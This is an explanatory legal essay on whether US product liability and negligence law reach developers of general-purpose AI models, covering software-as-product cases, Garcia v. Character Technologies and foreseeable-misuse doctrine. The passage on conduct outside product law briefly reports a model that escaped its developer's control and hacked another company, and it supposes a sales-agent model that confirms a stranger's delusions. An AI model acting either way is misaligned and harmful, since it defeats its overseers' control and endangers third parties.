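# Foreseeable misuse and the liability of general-purpose AI developers for products built on their models

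## How a model reaches an injured person through other companies' products

Product liability is the part of civil law that requires the makers and sellers of a product to pay for the injuries it causes, including injuries to bystanders. Courts developed its rules in cases about power tools, cars, cigarette lighters and smoke detectors. General-purpose models, which many writers call foundation models, are newer. They are AI models that one company trains to do many kinds of task and that other companies can build into their own products. The same model may be part of a hospital's record system, a bank's customer service line and a driving aid. When one of those products injures somebody, the company that trained the model may never have heard of the product.

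US courts have barely begun to decide how much of the loss that company should bear. Suits over harm from health-related AI rest mainly on state law, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), they are generally at an early stage and have yet to produce a ruling on the merits. For now, the best guide is the rules courts have made for other products and suppliers.

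### The chain from developer to patient

The developer trains and releases the general-purpose model. The integrator builds it into a product, with or without further training, and sells the product to a deployer, such as a hospital, which puts it to use. The user operates the product. The injured person may be the user or someone else, such as a patient who never touched the software.

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical case, an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains a language model, and the app's maker then fine-tunes it (trains it further to adapt its behaviour) on data from two unrelated hospitals. At least four organisations have therefore shaped the summary that the doctor reads.

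A car maker can remove a cracked brake and trace it to the firm that cast it, but an AI model is harder to take apart. Hopkins and colleagues compare modular parts to Lego bricks, which keep their shape whatever one attaches to them, and AI components to a blended soup, because nobody given only the fine-tuned model can easily separate what the original training contributed from what came later. Control is also spread along the supply chain. If the developer updates its model, the integrator's product may behave differently, and the integrator may be unable to reverse the change.

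Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a firm adapting someone else's model may know too little about that model to find the risks its own changes create, while the original developer is unlikely to predict every change that others will make. An integrator can raise the risk without bad intent by improving the model's abilities for a good purpose. Research they cite also found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety features even when nobody means it to.

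### What the developer keeps hold of

How much a developer can see and stop depends on how it supplies the model. The simplest arrangement is a chat service on the developer's own website or app. There is no integrator, so the developer also makes the finished product. It writes the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before every conversation), can watch for dangerous use, and can correct the model or suspend an account.

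A programming interface, or API, lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive its answers, while the model stays on computers that the developer controls. That company, the integrator, writes its own system prompt and wraps the model in its own software. According to Ramakrishnan's 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the developer can still screen requests for suspicious patterns, demand proof of identity before opening certain capabilities, and cut a customer off. It can also withdraw the model altogether. Under OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company normally gives customers at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and less if safety or compliance calls for it. The developer ordinarily does not see the integrator's screen, where somebody reads the answer and decides what to do with it.

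Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the interface. The customer supplies examples and gets a derivative copy that it can use or offer to others. The customer never holds the copy's weights, the numbers set by training, and the developer can revoke access to the copy as it can to the original. Ramakrishnan warns that this route can also remove safeguards, and that not every organisation has the monitoring capacity to catch it. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains how customers can fine-tune Google's models, but OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after 6 January 2027. Models that OpenAI's customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying model.

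The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them. Ramakrishnan treats publication as irreversible. A person with modest technical skill can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and a developer that later discovers a flaw cannot correct the copies already in circulation. Publication also has safety benefits, since outside researchers can inspect the weights directly. Some developers compromise by giving trusted parties full access and everyone else an interface. Ramakrishnan calls the safeguards on closed models "decidedly imperfect" but still a substantial protection against misuse.

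Developers impose contractual as well as technical controls. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review any AI recommendation to start, stop or adjust a patient's medication, "including dose", before it is carried out or reaches someone who might rely on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from automating high-stakes medical actions without human review. Both companies monitor use and may withdraw access from a customer who breaks the rules. These terms bind the customer that accepted them, but the patient has not agreed to them.

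### State law and the Restatements

Product liability in the United States comes from state rather than federal law, and Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, cautions that the states can differ significantly. To discuss the states' rules together, lawyers use the Restatements, which summarise the common law, the law that judges make by deciding cases. The American Law Institute, a private body, publishes them.

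The American Law Institute (2025) addresses its Restatements to courts and writes them as a judge would announce the law, rather than as statutory commands. A Restatement may set out the law as it stands or as a court might appropriately state it. No court has to follow one, but Balganesh (2022), in *Relying on Restatements*, notes that courts in every US jurisdiction cite them and that law students learn to treat them as "highly persuasive".

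Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1965, made sellers strictly liable for dangerously defective products, and most states adopted it. In 1998, the American Law Institute published a volume devoted to product liability as part of its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. The Institute says this volume supersedes section 402A, but many courts still cite the older section. The Institute has also begun a project on AI, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, which its council approved in October 2024.

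### Three kinds of defect

A plaintiff in a product case has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The 1998 Restatement recognises three kinds of defect, and CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints the definitions. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design. It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that design makes the product not reasonably safe. It is defective for failure to warn when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting them makes the product not reasonably safe.

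The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) describes one case each of an alleged manufacturing defect, design defect and inadequate warning. In the first, a child was burned while playing with a disposable lighter whose safety latch was missing, perhaps because that one lighter was badly made. In the second, a factory machine injured a worker's hand when a colleague accidentally started it, and the employer was later able to fit a barrier guard that the manufacturer had left off. In the third, a family put a smoke detector in a spot that smoke does not easily reach, and the manufacturer had put its warning about such spots in seven pages of small print. In all three cases, the court found enough evidence for a jury to consider.

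Some courts decide whether a design is defective by asking whether the product met the safety expectations of ordinary consumers. Most states now prefer to weigh the safety gained by a change in design against its cost.

Every copy of a given version of a model is identical, so a wrong answer is hard to describe as a manufacturing defect, meaning a bad unit from a good production line. Most arguments about AI will probably concern design and warnings instead. A wrong answer alone may not be enough to prove a defect either. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), a case about a truck whose rear axle came loose, the Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury to look for a deviation from Ford's own specifications. The court added that Texas law does not generally accept a product's failure alone as proof that the product was defective.

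### Strict liability, negligence and the choice of defendant

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. Under section 402A, a seller is liable "although the seller has exercised all possible care", even if the injured person had no contract with it. In the landmark case, *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a piece of wood flew out of a power tool and struck a man in the forehead. The Supreme Court of California held the manufacturer strictly liable, reasoning that manufacturers should bear the cost of injuries from defective products because the people who get hurt cannot protect themselves.

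Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty, breached it, and thereby caused a loss for which a court can award money. Judges usually decide whether a manufacturer was careful enough by comparing the cost of a further precaution with its benefit, so a maker of riskier products must take more care.

Strict liability and negligence differ less in practice than on paper. The Congressional Research Service observed in its 2014 overview that many courts apply true strict liability only to manufacturing defects, and judge design and warnings by something close to negligence while still calling it strict. The 1998 definitions also resemble negligence, with their "reasonable" alternatives and "foreseeable" risks. The main remaining difference is that a strict liability trial examines the condition of the product,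 while a negligence trial examines the conduct of the company, which for an AI developer would include its testing, monitoring and response to complaints. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence suits general-purpose models better, partly because it takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people.

In the nineteenth century, an injured person could usually sue only the seller with whom he or she had a contract. According to a history of product liability on the legal site Lawfare, *MacPherson v. Buick* ended that limit in the early twentieth century. Today, the general rule is that the manufacturer and any seller in the chain of distribution may be strictly liable, though statutes in many states qualify this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Products Liability Issues*, a survey of the 50 states. A hospital normally uses a product and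 does not sell it, so a claim against the hospital would ordinarily rest on negligence.

Two rules limit how far that broad liability reaches model developers. Section 402A covers only products that reach the user without substantial change in their condition. The component parts doctrine protects the supplier of a component that is not itself defective, unless the supplier substantially took part in the integration that made the finished product defective.

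### The dosing assistant

In a hypothetical case, an integrator sells hospitals a program that suggests drug doses for patients. The program runs on a general-purpose model, which the integrator accesses through the developer's programming interface. The developer's terms require a professional to review any medical output. The integrator fine-tunes the model on hospital notes and removes the message that asks for this review before anyone acts on a suggested dose. The developer has received reports of decimal-point errors in other uses of the model, but not in this product.

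The assistant suggests a dose ten times too high, and a nurse acts on it. The patient's loss comes to $2 million. The facts so far don't show whether the error came from the original model or from the training on hospital notes.

The patient can sue the hospital and the integrator, and the claims against them look fairly ordinary. The claim against the developer is the hard one, and a court would have to work through these questions:

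1. Is the model a product at all, or is it a service or a body of information to which product liability does not apply?
2. How far must a maker guard against uses that it never intended?
3. Should this developer have expected somebody to act on a dose without the review its terms demanded, and do the earlier error reports count against it?
4. When does the supplier of a component answer for a finished product that another company designed?
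5. Is a general-purpose model that kind of component, and did the developer take a substantial part in the integration by letting the integrator fine-tune through its interface?
6. Did the review term amount to an adequate warning, and could the developer rely on the integrator to pass it on to the hospital?
7. Did the integrator's changes shift responsibility away from the developer, can anyone prove where the error arose, and how should the court divide the $2 million?
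8. If the hospital were in the European Union, which has its own rules on software and components, which of these answers would change?

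## Whether software and AI models count as products

Strict product liability applies only to companies that sell or otherwise distribute products. If a general-purpose model is a service or information, an injured person must usually prove that the developer was negligent.

The question of whether software counts as a product hardly arises in a few states. In *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction/Personal Injury Products Liability Litigation* (2023), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California with claims from across the country, both sides agreed that Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina and Virginia do not recognise strict product liability, and that Ohio's statute covers only tangible things. Most other states leave the question to judges, who often start from the 1998 Restatement.

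### The Restatement's definition

Section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption", which covers movable things such as ladders and cars. Other things, such as electricity and buildings, count as products when people distribute and use them in much the same way. Services are not products, even when businesses sell them.

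Most courts hold that electricity becomes a product once it passes through the customer's meter. That may help a plaintiff whose case concerns a model offered through a programming interface, since the model, like a power station, stays with the supplier while customers use its output.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability took no position on whether software is a product. Its commentary noted that scholars had long urged courts to treat software as one, and it referred judges to the law of commercial sales, which treats mass-marketed software as goods and software written for one customer as a service.

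### Flight charts and a mushroom guide

Courts had already faced a similar problem with printed information. Jeppesen, which sells navigation charts to pilots, lost several suits after air crashes. *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1981) concerned an airliner that crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. Jeppesen's chart showed the approach from above and from the side. The two drawings appeared to share a scale, but one covered fifteen miles and the other three. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld a finding that the chart was a defective product. The Restatement suggests it is better to treat a false chart instead as a misrepresentation on which the user may rely.

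In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a mushroom guide were not a product, though the printed volume might be. Two mushroom enthusiasts had sued the publisher after they relied on the guide to tell them which wild mushrooms were safe and became severely ill. The court distinguished the Jeppesen cases, which had treated flight charts as products. It compared a flight chart to a compass, since both are technical tools, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass.

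Courts have treated aeronautical charts as products, but not the mushroom guide in *Winter*, although both misled people who trusted them. The difference seems to depend on whether people use the thing as an instrument or read it for what it says. A general-purpose model can be either, depending on whether someone asks it to compute a descent rate or write an essay on fungi. The *Winter* judges also suggested, in a remark not needed for their decision, that software might be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

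Later courts have relied on *Winter* mainly to reject claims about content. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), parents of murdered schoolchildren sued the makers and distributors of violent games, films and websites that the 14-year-old killer had used. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the ideas in that material were not products.

### The software cases

Software built into a machine is the easiest kind to classify. In a 2021 case from Michigan, a federal court treated the program that ran an assembly line as part of the line. By that reasoning, a car or an infusion pump with a model inside it is plainly a product, but this doesn't settle whether the model on its own is one.

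The leading early case on standalone apps is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). The messaging app Snapchat had a filter that displayed the user's speed, and many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour. *From Dolls to Downloads* (Johnson, 2025) recounts how the parents of two boys who died in a high-speed crash sued over the filter. The Ninth Circuit let their negligent design claim proceed and described Snap as a manufacturer with a duty to design a reasonably safe product. It assumed, without argument, that the filter was a product.

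In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial court held that the ride-hailing company's app was a product for the purposes of the plaintiff's claim. A Lyft driver had struck the plaintiff, who blamed the app for distracting the driver. The court reasoned that the claim arose from a defect in the app's design and not from any idea the app expressed.

Other courts have refused to treat software as a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the designer of a risk-scoring model that New Jersey courts used to help decide whom to release before trial, after a man released with its help killed her son. The federal appeals court that covers New Jersey rejected the claim because nobody had distributed the model commercially and because "information, guidance, ideas, and recommendations" are not products. The decision does not bind later courts, but its second reason could apply to much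 of what general-purpose models produce. In 2023 a federal court in Washington State held that a health program a jail used to monitor prisoners' medical conditions was software provided as a service. The facts of that case are close to those of hospital AI, though the Northern District of California observed that such rulings offer little reasoning.

The Northern District's own ruling is the most thorough of the group. Hundreds of families had sued the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat, alleging that the platforms' design addicted and harmed children. The companies argued that the platforms were services, and the families argued that they were products. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected both positions as "all or nothing." She found that the platforms were not tangible, because the phone, not the platform, vibrates in the user's hand. She also found that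 the companies' use of the job title "product manager" did not prove that the platforms were products.

She then asked whether each alleged defect resembled a feature of a physical product or was closer to ideas and expression. Missing parental controls and weak age checks resembled the lack of a child lock on a medicine bottle or a television. Missing limits on screen time resembled the lack of a timer or an alarm. The obstacles to deleting an account had nothing to do with content, and users had to get past them without help from the company's staff, so they did not resemble a service either. All of these defects could support product claims.

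Some allegations were barred before this test was applied. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that shields online platforms from liability for other people's content, barred the claims about recommendation algorithms. The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, barred the claim about when the platforms sent their own notifications.

A month earlier, in October 2023, a California state court handling parallel suits reached the opposite conclusion, holding that social media platforms are not products but allowing negligence claims to continue. At least one of those claims succeeded. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) report in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* that in March 2026 a jury found the companies behind Instagram and YouTube negligent in designing and operating their platforms, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in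 the plaintiff's harm. Plaintiffs can therefore still win if a court decides that a platform is not a product, but they lose the strict liability claim, which requires no proof of carelessness.

In *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025), the Missouri Court of Appeals held that Lyft's app is a product. This ruling carries more weight than most of those above because an appeals court directly decided the question. But the case concerned a ride-hailing app, and Ramakrishnan still describes the status of AI models as unsettled.

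### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first major ruling on a chatbot came from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Character.AI is an app where people talk with invented characters, generated by the company's own language model. Sewell Setzer III started using it in April 2023, when he was 14. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became dependent on it within a few months, withdrew from family and school life, and came to believe he was in love with one of the characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google, where the founders had previously worked on language models.

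The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before either side had gathered evidence. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what caused the boy's death.

To decide whether the app was a product, Conway separated Garcia's allegations about content from those about design. The content allegations included sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. The design allegations were that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or screen out indecent material, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the harm may have come through the conversations, but that they were possible only because of the alleged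 design defects. She also allowed Garcia to pursue Google as the supplier of a component.

In this case, one company built both the model and the app. Conway did not decide whether a general-purpose model is a product when another firm builds the app around it.

The defendants' other main argument was that the First Amendment barred the whole suit, because users have a right to receive what the characters say. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The defendants had compared the app to video games and social media, which receive constitutional protection, without explaining why words that a language model strings together express anything. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about content moderation. Barrett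 had asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful.

Law professor Eric Goldman criticizes both rulings in a post on his blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argues that strings of words are speech by definition, and that the only open question is who the speaker is. He would hold that intangible things are never products. He also thinks the line between an app and its ideas is an illusion, because nobody can describe the app's defects without discussing what it says, and because the design is itself part of the developer's expression.

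The objection is strong for some of Garcia's allegations, because a character's stutters and its claims to be human are hard to separate from its words. It is much weaker for a missing age check, which a company could add without changing any conversation. Goldman replies that the First Amendment forbids the government to require age checks online, so an app cannot be defective for lacking one. A month after his post, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages, so his argument no longer holds as a general rule.

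Goldman's point about speech could matter more than the one about products. A plaintiff who loses on product status can fall back on negligence, as the California cases show. *Suicides, Settlements and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* is a commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, whose author believes that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. If courts agree, it argues, most tort claims, including negligence, would probably fail unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence.

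### How the case ended

No higher court reviewed Conway's ruling. She refused in July 2025 to certify it for an early appeal, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026. According to *AI Chatbot Lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), the plaintiffs withdrew the case for good on 15 October 2026, three days after Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection. The settlement terms are not on the public docket.

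Moen, who compiled his record for an app company's website, found no substantive ruling in a chatbot-harm case other than *Garcia* as of 25 October 2026, and no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. He searched federal dockets and state attorneys general's websites, so he could have missed a state court ruling. Still, it appears that no court had yet followed or rejected *Garcia* in a comparable case. Lawyers writing for Chambers read the decision as extending the federal social media court's method, which looks at functions and design, to standalone AI systems. That fairly describes one trial judge's reasoning, but other judges are free to disagree.

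The next rulings may come from suits against OpenAI. In February 2026 California's courts grouped a number of these under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". McWaters and Stubblefield take the title as a sign that judges are receptive to product claims, but it does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In Florida, a woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the attacker. OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss her suit. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she answered in October that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct. Her argument may give a second federal judge reason to decide the question Conway left open.

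State governments have largely avoided the question of whether AI models are products. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general announced separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October. Moen describes the state suits as consumer-protection cases, and a claim that a company deceived consumers does not depend on whether it sold them a product.

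### The argument over software liability

McWaters and Stubblefield write that for decades, courts generally handled software disputes under contract law, based on the agreement a user must accept before running the program. These agreements typically supply the software "as is" and limit what the user can recover.

Another rule kept most software failures out of tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Under the economic loss rule, a person who has suffered only a financial loss, with no injury or damage to other property, generally has to seek compensation under a contract. A business that loses a day's sales when a program crashes therefore usually has no product liability claim, even if the program counts as a product. This helps explain why there are so few old precedents on software.

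Neither barrier does much to block a claim for bodily injury. The economic loss rule does not apply to such a claim, and an injured bystander never accepted the licence. The 1998 Restatement also bars the seller of a new product from using a disclaimer to defeat an otherwise valid claim for harm to a person. As software moves into cars and hospitals, the stronger objection is about who would have to pay.

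Much software comes from people who give it away. A volunteer who earns nothing from a program cannot add the cost of insurance to its price, and may stop publishing if exposed to liability. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer publishes a model's weights for no commercial purpose, and a hobbyist builds the model into a free app. If courts stretched product liability to reach the developer, the same reasoning would make the hobbyist liable as another distributor in the chain, which Ramakrishnan finds far less plausible. The Restatement covers only commercial distribution, so neither would be liable under it.

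Supporters of liability reply that the maker is best placed to prevent flaws. Johnson quotes a California court that made this argument in *Neville v. Snap*, a suit by families whose children had overdosed on drugs bought through Snapchat. The court asked whether the loss should fall on an innocent purchaser or on a supplier that can remove defects and spread the cost through its prices and insurance. It compared today's users to early twentieth-century consumers, who could no longer inspect mass-produced goods for themselves.

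This reply is strongest against a company that sells access to a model on its own computers, because that company can test the model, monitor its use, correct it and charge for the risk. It is weaker against a volunteer. Publishers of open-weight models, even rich companies, fall in between because they can test a model before release but cannot repair copies that others have downloaded. The disagreement is therefore less about whether code is tangible than about which suppliers have the money and control to make liability useful.

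### Risky conduct that product law does not reach

Even if every court treated models as products, product liability would cover only harm that follows from selling or distributing them. Ramakrishnan lists five situations in which a developer could cause serious harm and fall outside it, or probably outside it:

- **Storage.** The developer guards the weights carelessly, and an insider steals them and uses the model to kill people.
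- **Transfer.** The developer sends the model to a government agency for classified testing without proper precautions, and a hostile state intercepts it.
- **Publication without a commercial motive.** The developer publishes the weights after poor testing, and the model harms a user. If the developer published them for business advantage, product law arguably does apply.
- **Private access.** The developer gives a copy to an outside tester without checking the tester's security, and somebody steals it there.
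- **Internal use.** The developer never releases the model but uses it as a sales agent, and in an online conversation it confirms a stranger's delusions about his brother, whom the stranger then attacks.

Ramakrishnan notes that internal use has already caused at least one incident, in which an advanced model escaped its developer's control and hacked into another company. Courts have extended product liability beyond sales, for example to firms that lease out equipment, but those firms were distributing goods for profit. In all five situations, a victim could still sue for negligence, which doesn't require a sale, though a court might limit the developer's duty on policy grounds.

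His other concern is how juries decide product claims. Under California's standard instruction on design defects, jurors weigh a design's risks against its benefits and consider the cost of a safer alternative. That works for a system prompt that tells a model to please its users, because somebody wrote the prompt and could have written a different one. It works badly for a dangerous tendency that emerged in training, because no engineer chose it. The natural complaint in that case is that the company tested too little before release, which jurors would consider directly under a negligence instruction. Ramakrishnan concludes that product law can supplement negligence for AI but cannot replace it.

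### The dosing assistant

Under the *Garcia* test, the patient's strongest product claim is against the integrator for removing the message that asked for professional review. Like a missing child lock, this is a feature of the program that a court can judge without judging what the model said. The integrator also sells the program to hospitals generally, which makes it look more like mass-marketed software than a custom job, though the ruling on the jail's health program points the other way. The claim against the developer is harder because the model produced only a number. The patient would compare that number to a false reading on a flight chart, which users are meant to act on without interpreting. The developer would cite *Rodgers*, where the court held that recommendations are not products. The chart seems the closer comparison for a dose calculated for one patient, but no court has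 yet decided the point for a general-purpose model. If the developer won on this point, the patient would have to prove negligence.

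## How courts moved from intended use to foreseeable misuse

In both strict liability and negligence cases, the maker of a product can often argue that somebody misused it. This was a strong defence in the early 1960s, when courts asked whether a product was safe for its intended use, and a person who used it in another way had little claim. Over the next fifteen years, most courts began to ask whether it was also safe for uses that the maker did not intend but should have expected from ordinary human behaviour.

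### From Greenman to Barker

The older test, "intended use", appears in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). Greenman was turning wood on a tool sold partly as a lathe, so the Supreme Court of California did not need to look beyond that test. Section 402A, published two years later, was about as narrow. It imposed no liability for mishandling or excessive use, according to In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*. One of the American Law Institute's examples of mishandling was a customer who knocks a bottle against a radiator to get the cap off.

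*Evans v. General Motors* (1966) shows how much the intended-use test could exclude. The driver of a Chevrolet station wagon died when another car hit its side. The suit blamed the wagon's X-shaped frame, which had no side rails to protect the people inside. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that GM could foresee collisions but rejected the claim because "the intended purpose of an automobile does not include its participation in collisions". GM therefore had no duty to plan for them.

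Two years later, in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), the Eighth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion. A head-on crash had driven the steering shaft of a Chevrolet Corvair back into the driver's head. The judges reasoned that people buy cars to travel on roads full of other cars, and that collisions are a "frequent and inevitable" result. They cited estimates that between a quarter and two thirds of all cars are at some point in an accident that kills or injures someone. GM had to take reasonable care that its design did not make injuries worse, but it did not have to build a crash-proof car, and it would pay only for harm beyond what the crash would have caused anyway.

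A collision is an accident and not exactly a misuse, but the same reasoning applied easily to misuse. If a car maker must allow for predictable crashes, it is hard to see why it may ignore the predictable carelessness that causes most of them. The Seventh Circuit abandoned its own *Evans* decision in 1977.

California completed the shift from intended use to foreseeable misuse in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Ray Barker, who had little training, was lifting lumber on sloping ground with a high-lift loader. The loader began to tip, he jumped off, and falling lumber hit him. The trial judge told the jury to ask whether the loader was unreasonably dangerous "for its intended use", and the jury found for the manufacturer. The state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because of that instruction. A jury might well think that nobody intends a novice to use a loader on a slope, but that any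 manufacturer should expect it to happen. The court let plaintiffs prove a design defect either by consumers' expectations or by weighing risks against benefits. Under the first test, the product must be as safe as consumers expect when someone uses it "in an intended or reasonably foreseeable manner".

### How much a maker must expect

The 1998 Restatement adopted the wider view. According to its commentary, the foreseeable risks in its definitions of defect include those of foreseeable misuse, alteration and modification, but sellers need not take precautions against every conceivable abuse. In one illustration, a college student climbs the back of a wooden chair to reach a high shelf, and the top bar breaks. The chair maker is not liable, because the student's conduct was very unreasonable and a chair strong enough to withstand it would cost everyone more.

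Nobody has turned "reasonably foreseeable" into a rule that designers can apply with confidence. Louisiana's statute covers any use that a manufacturer should reasonably expect "of ordinary persons in the same or similar circumstances". A technical standard for machine tools uses the phrase "readily predictable human behavior". An unnamed judge quoted by In Compliance Magazine wrote that foreseeability "does not encompass the far reaches of pessimistic imagination". These formulas are easier to apply after an accident than during design.

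Courts have reached different conclusions about which misuses are foreseeable. In Compliance Magazine lists outcomes that David Owen, a product liability scholar, collected for his treatise. Courts found it foreseeable that a baby would drink furniture polish from a bright red container that resembled a soft drink, and that workers would disable a machine's safety devices. They found it unforeseeable that someone would hurl a beer bottle against a utility pole. Courts have disagreed about whether it is foreseeable that young people will rock a vending machine until it falls on them, or that children will play with a petrol can that lacks a child-proof cap.

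A manufacturer's conduct can make a misuse more foreseeable. People are more likely to remove a guard that gets in the way of their work, or to copy a risky use shown in an advertisement. A misuse that nobody could have expected at the time of sale may also become foreseeable as reports come in, and a company that sold a sound product may then have to warn customers or recall the product. Manufacturers complain that a plaintiff can treat such a warning as an admission that the company foresaw the misuse.

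### What misuse does in a lawsuit, and who must prove it

Misuse can defeat or shrink a claim in three ways, and the burden of proof differs between them.

Evidence of misuse may show that the product had no defect. The plaintiff has to prove a defect, and in most states that means proving that the product was unsafe in an intended or foreseeable use. Breaking a bottle by hurling it at a pole doesn't prove that the bottle was defective. In California, under *Barker*, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court reasoned that the manufacturer has most of the evidence on those points. Most other states leave the burden of proof on this question with the plaintiff.

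Misuse may also break the chain of causation, so that the law treats someone's conduct, rather than the product's defect, as the cause of the injury. The plaintiff must prove that the defect probably played a substantial part in causing it, and under Florida law loses if the probabilities are evenly balanced. The manufacturer may argue that the misuse was the sole cause. In California it must prove this as a defence, and the standard jury instruction requires the misuse to have been "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable". States differ on who must prove misuse, and the 1998 Restatement leaves this to local law.

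At its mildest, misuse only reduces the damages to reflect the victim's own fault. The manufacturer must prove that the victim was at fault and that this contributed to the injury. California extended this rule to strict liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), in which a driver died after being thrown out through his car door. GM had evidence that he was drunk and had used neither the shoulder harness nor the door lock. Under such a rule, a victim who was 30 per cent at fault may recover 70 per cent of the loss, where older law would have given nothing. Many states, however, still bar a plaintiff who bears more than half of the blame. An innocent bystander's damages are not reduced on this ground, but the manufacturer may still pay only part of them, because some states let the jury assign a share of the fault to someone else, such as the person who misused the product.

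### Cologne, speed and missing guards

Whether a misuse is foreseeable depends largely on how broadly the court describes it. In *Moran v. Fabergé* (1975), two teenagers were trying to scent a candle when one of them poured cologne on it just below the flame. The cologne, which was mostly alcohol, flared up and burned the other, a 17-year-old girl. Fabergé argued that it could not have foreseen anyone doing this. Maryland's highest court agreed that it probably could not, but held that Fabergé only needed to foresee that a highly flammable liquid might somehow come close to a flame in an ordinary home. The jury could find that Fabergé should have added a few words of warning to the label, which would have cost almost nothing.

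In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), the driver had been drinking heavily and was doing more than 100 miles an hour in a Mercury Cougar when the tread came off a rear tyre. He died, and his passenger was injured. The tyres that came with the car were safe only up to about 85. The Fifth Circuit, applying Louisiana law, held Ford liable for failing to warn drivers adequately. Ford had built a car that could exceed 100 and marketed it with an eye to young drivers, so it should have expected that one of them would drive it that fast. The owner's manual mentioned high-speed tyres but did not convey the danger.

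Courts have been more protective of manufacturers when somebody defeats a safety device on purpose. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastic-moulding machine had a gate with a transparent shield that kept the operator's hands away from the moving parts. The employer made beads on a nylon cord, which could not pass through the closed gate, so it cut a hole in the shield. Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old worker, put his hand through the hole and was badly hurt. Although there was evidence that the manufacturer knew about the difficulty the employer, its customer, was having, New York's highest court dismissed the claim. It held that a manufacturer must deliver a safe machine but need not design one that is "impossible to abuse", and that foreseeability does not help a plaintiff when a third party consciously bypasses the safety features.

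*Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) limited that protection. A grocery store had removed the guard from its meat grinder, and another 17-year-old, Luis Liriano, lost his hand and part of his forearm in the machine. Under *Robinson* he could not argue that the design was defective, but the same New York court held that he could still argue failure to warn. Designing a machine to withstand every alteration is difficult and expensive, but a warning not to run the grinder without its guard is cheap, and the duty to warn requires only that the risk be foreseeable.

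Hobart replied that everyone knows a meat grinder is dangerous. When the case returned to the federal appeals court in New York, Judge Guido Calabresi answered that a warning can also tell a new employee that guards exist and that he need not use the machine without one. Calabresi also required Hobart to show that a warning would have made no difference, reasoning that omitting a warning is wrongful precisely because it tends to lead to this kind of accident. Hobart's share of the blame was small, however. The jury had assigned it 5 per cent and the store 95, and a second jury then found Liriano one-third responsible for his own injury.

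The cost of prevention explains the different outcomes in *Moran* and *Robinson* better than foreseeability alone. An employer cutting a hole in a gate that stops its production is surely more predictable than a teenager perfuming a candle. A label on a bottle or a sticker on a grinder is cheap, but it may be impossible to build a machine that a determined customer cannot alter.

### Benavides v. Tesla

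Courts developed these rules in cases about products that the user controlled. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami applied them to a car that did part of the driving.

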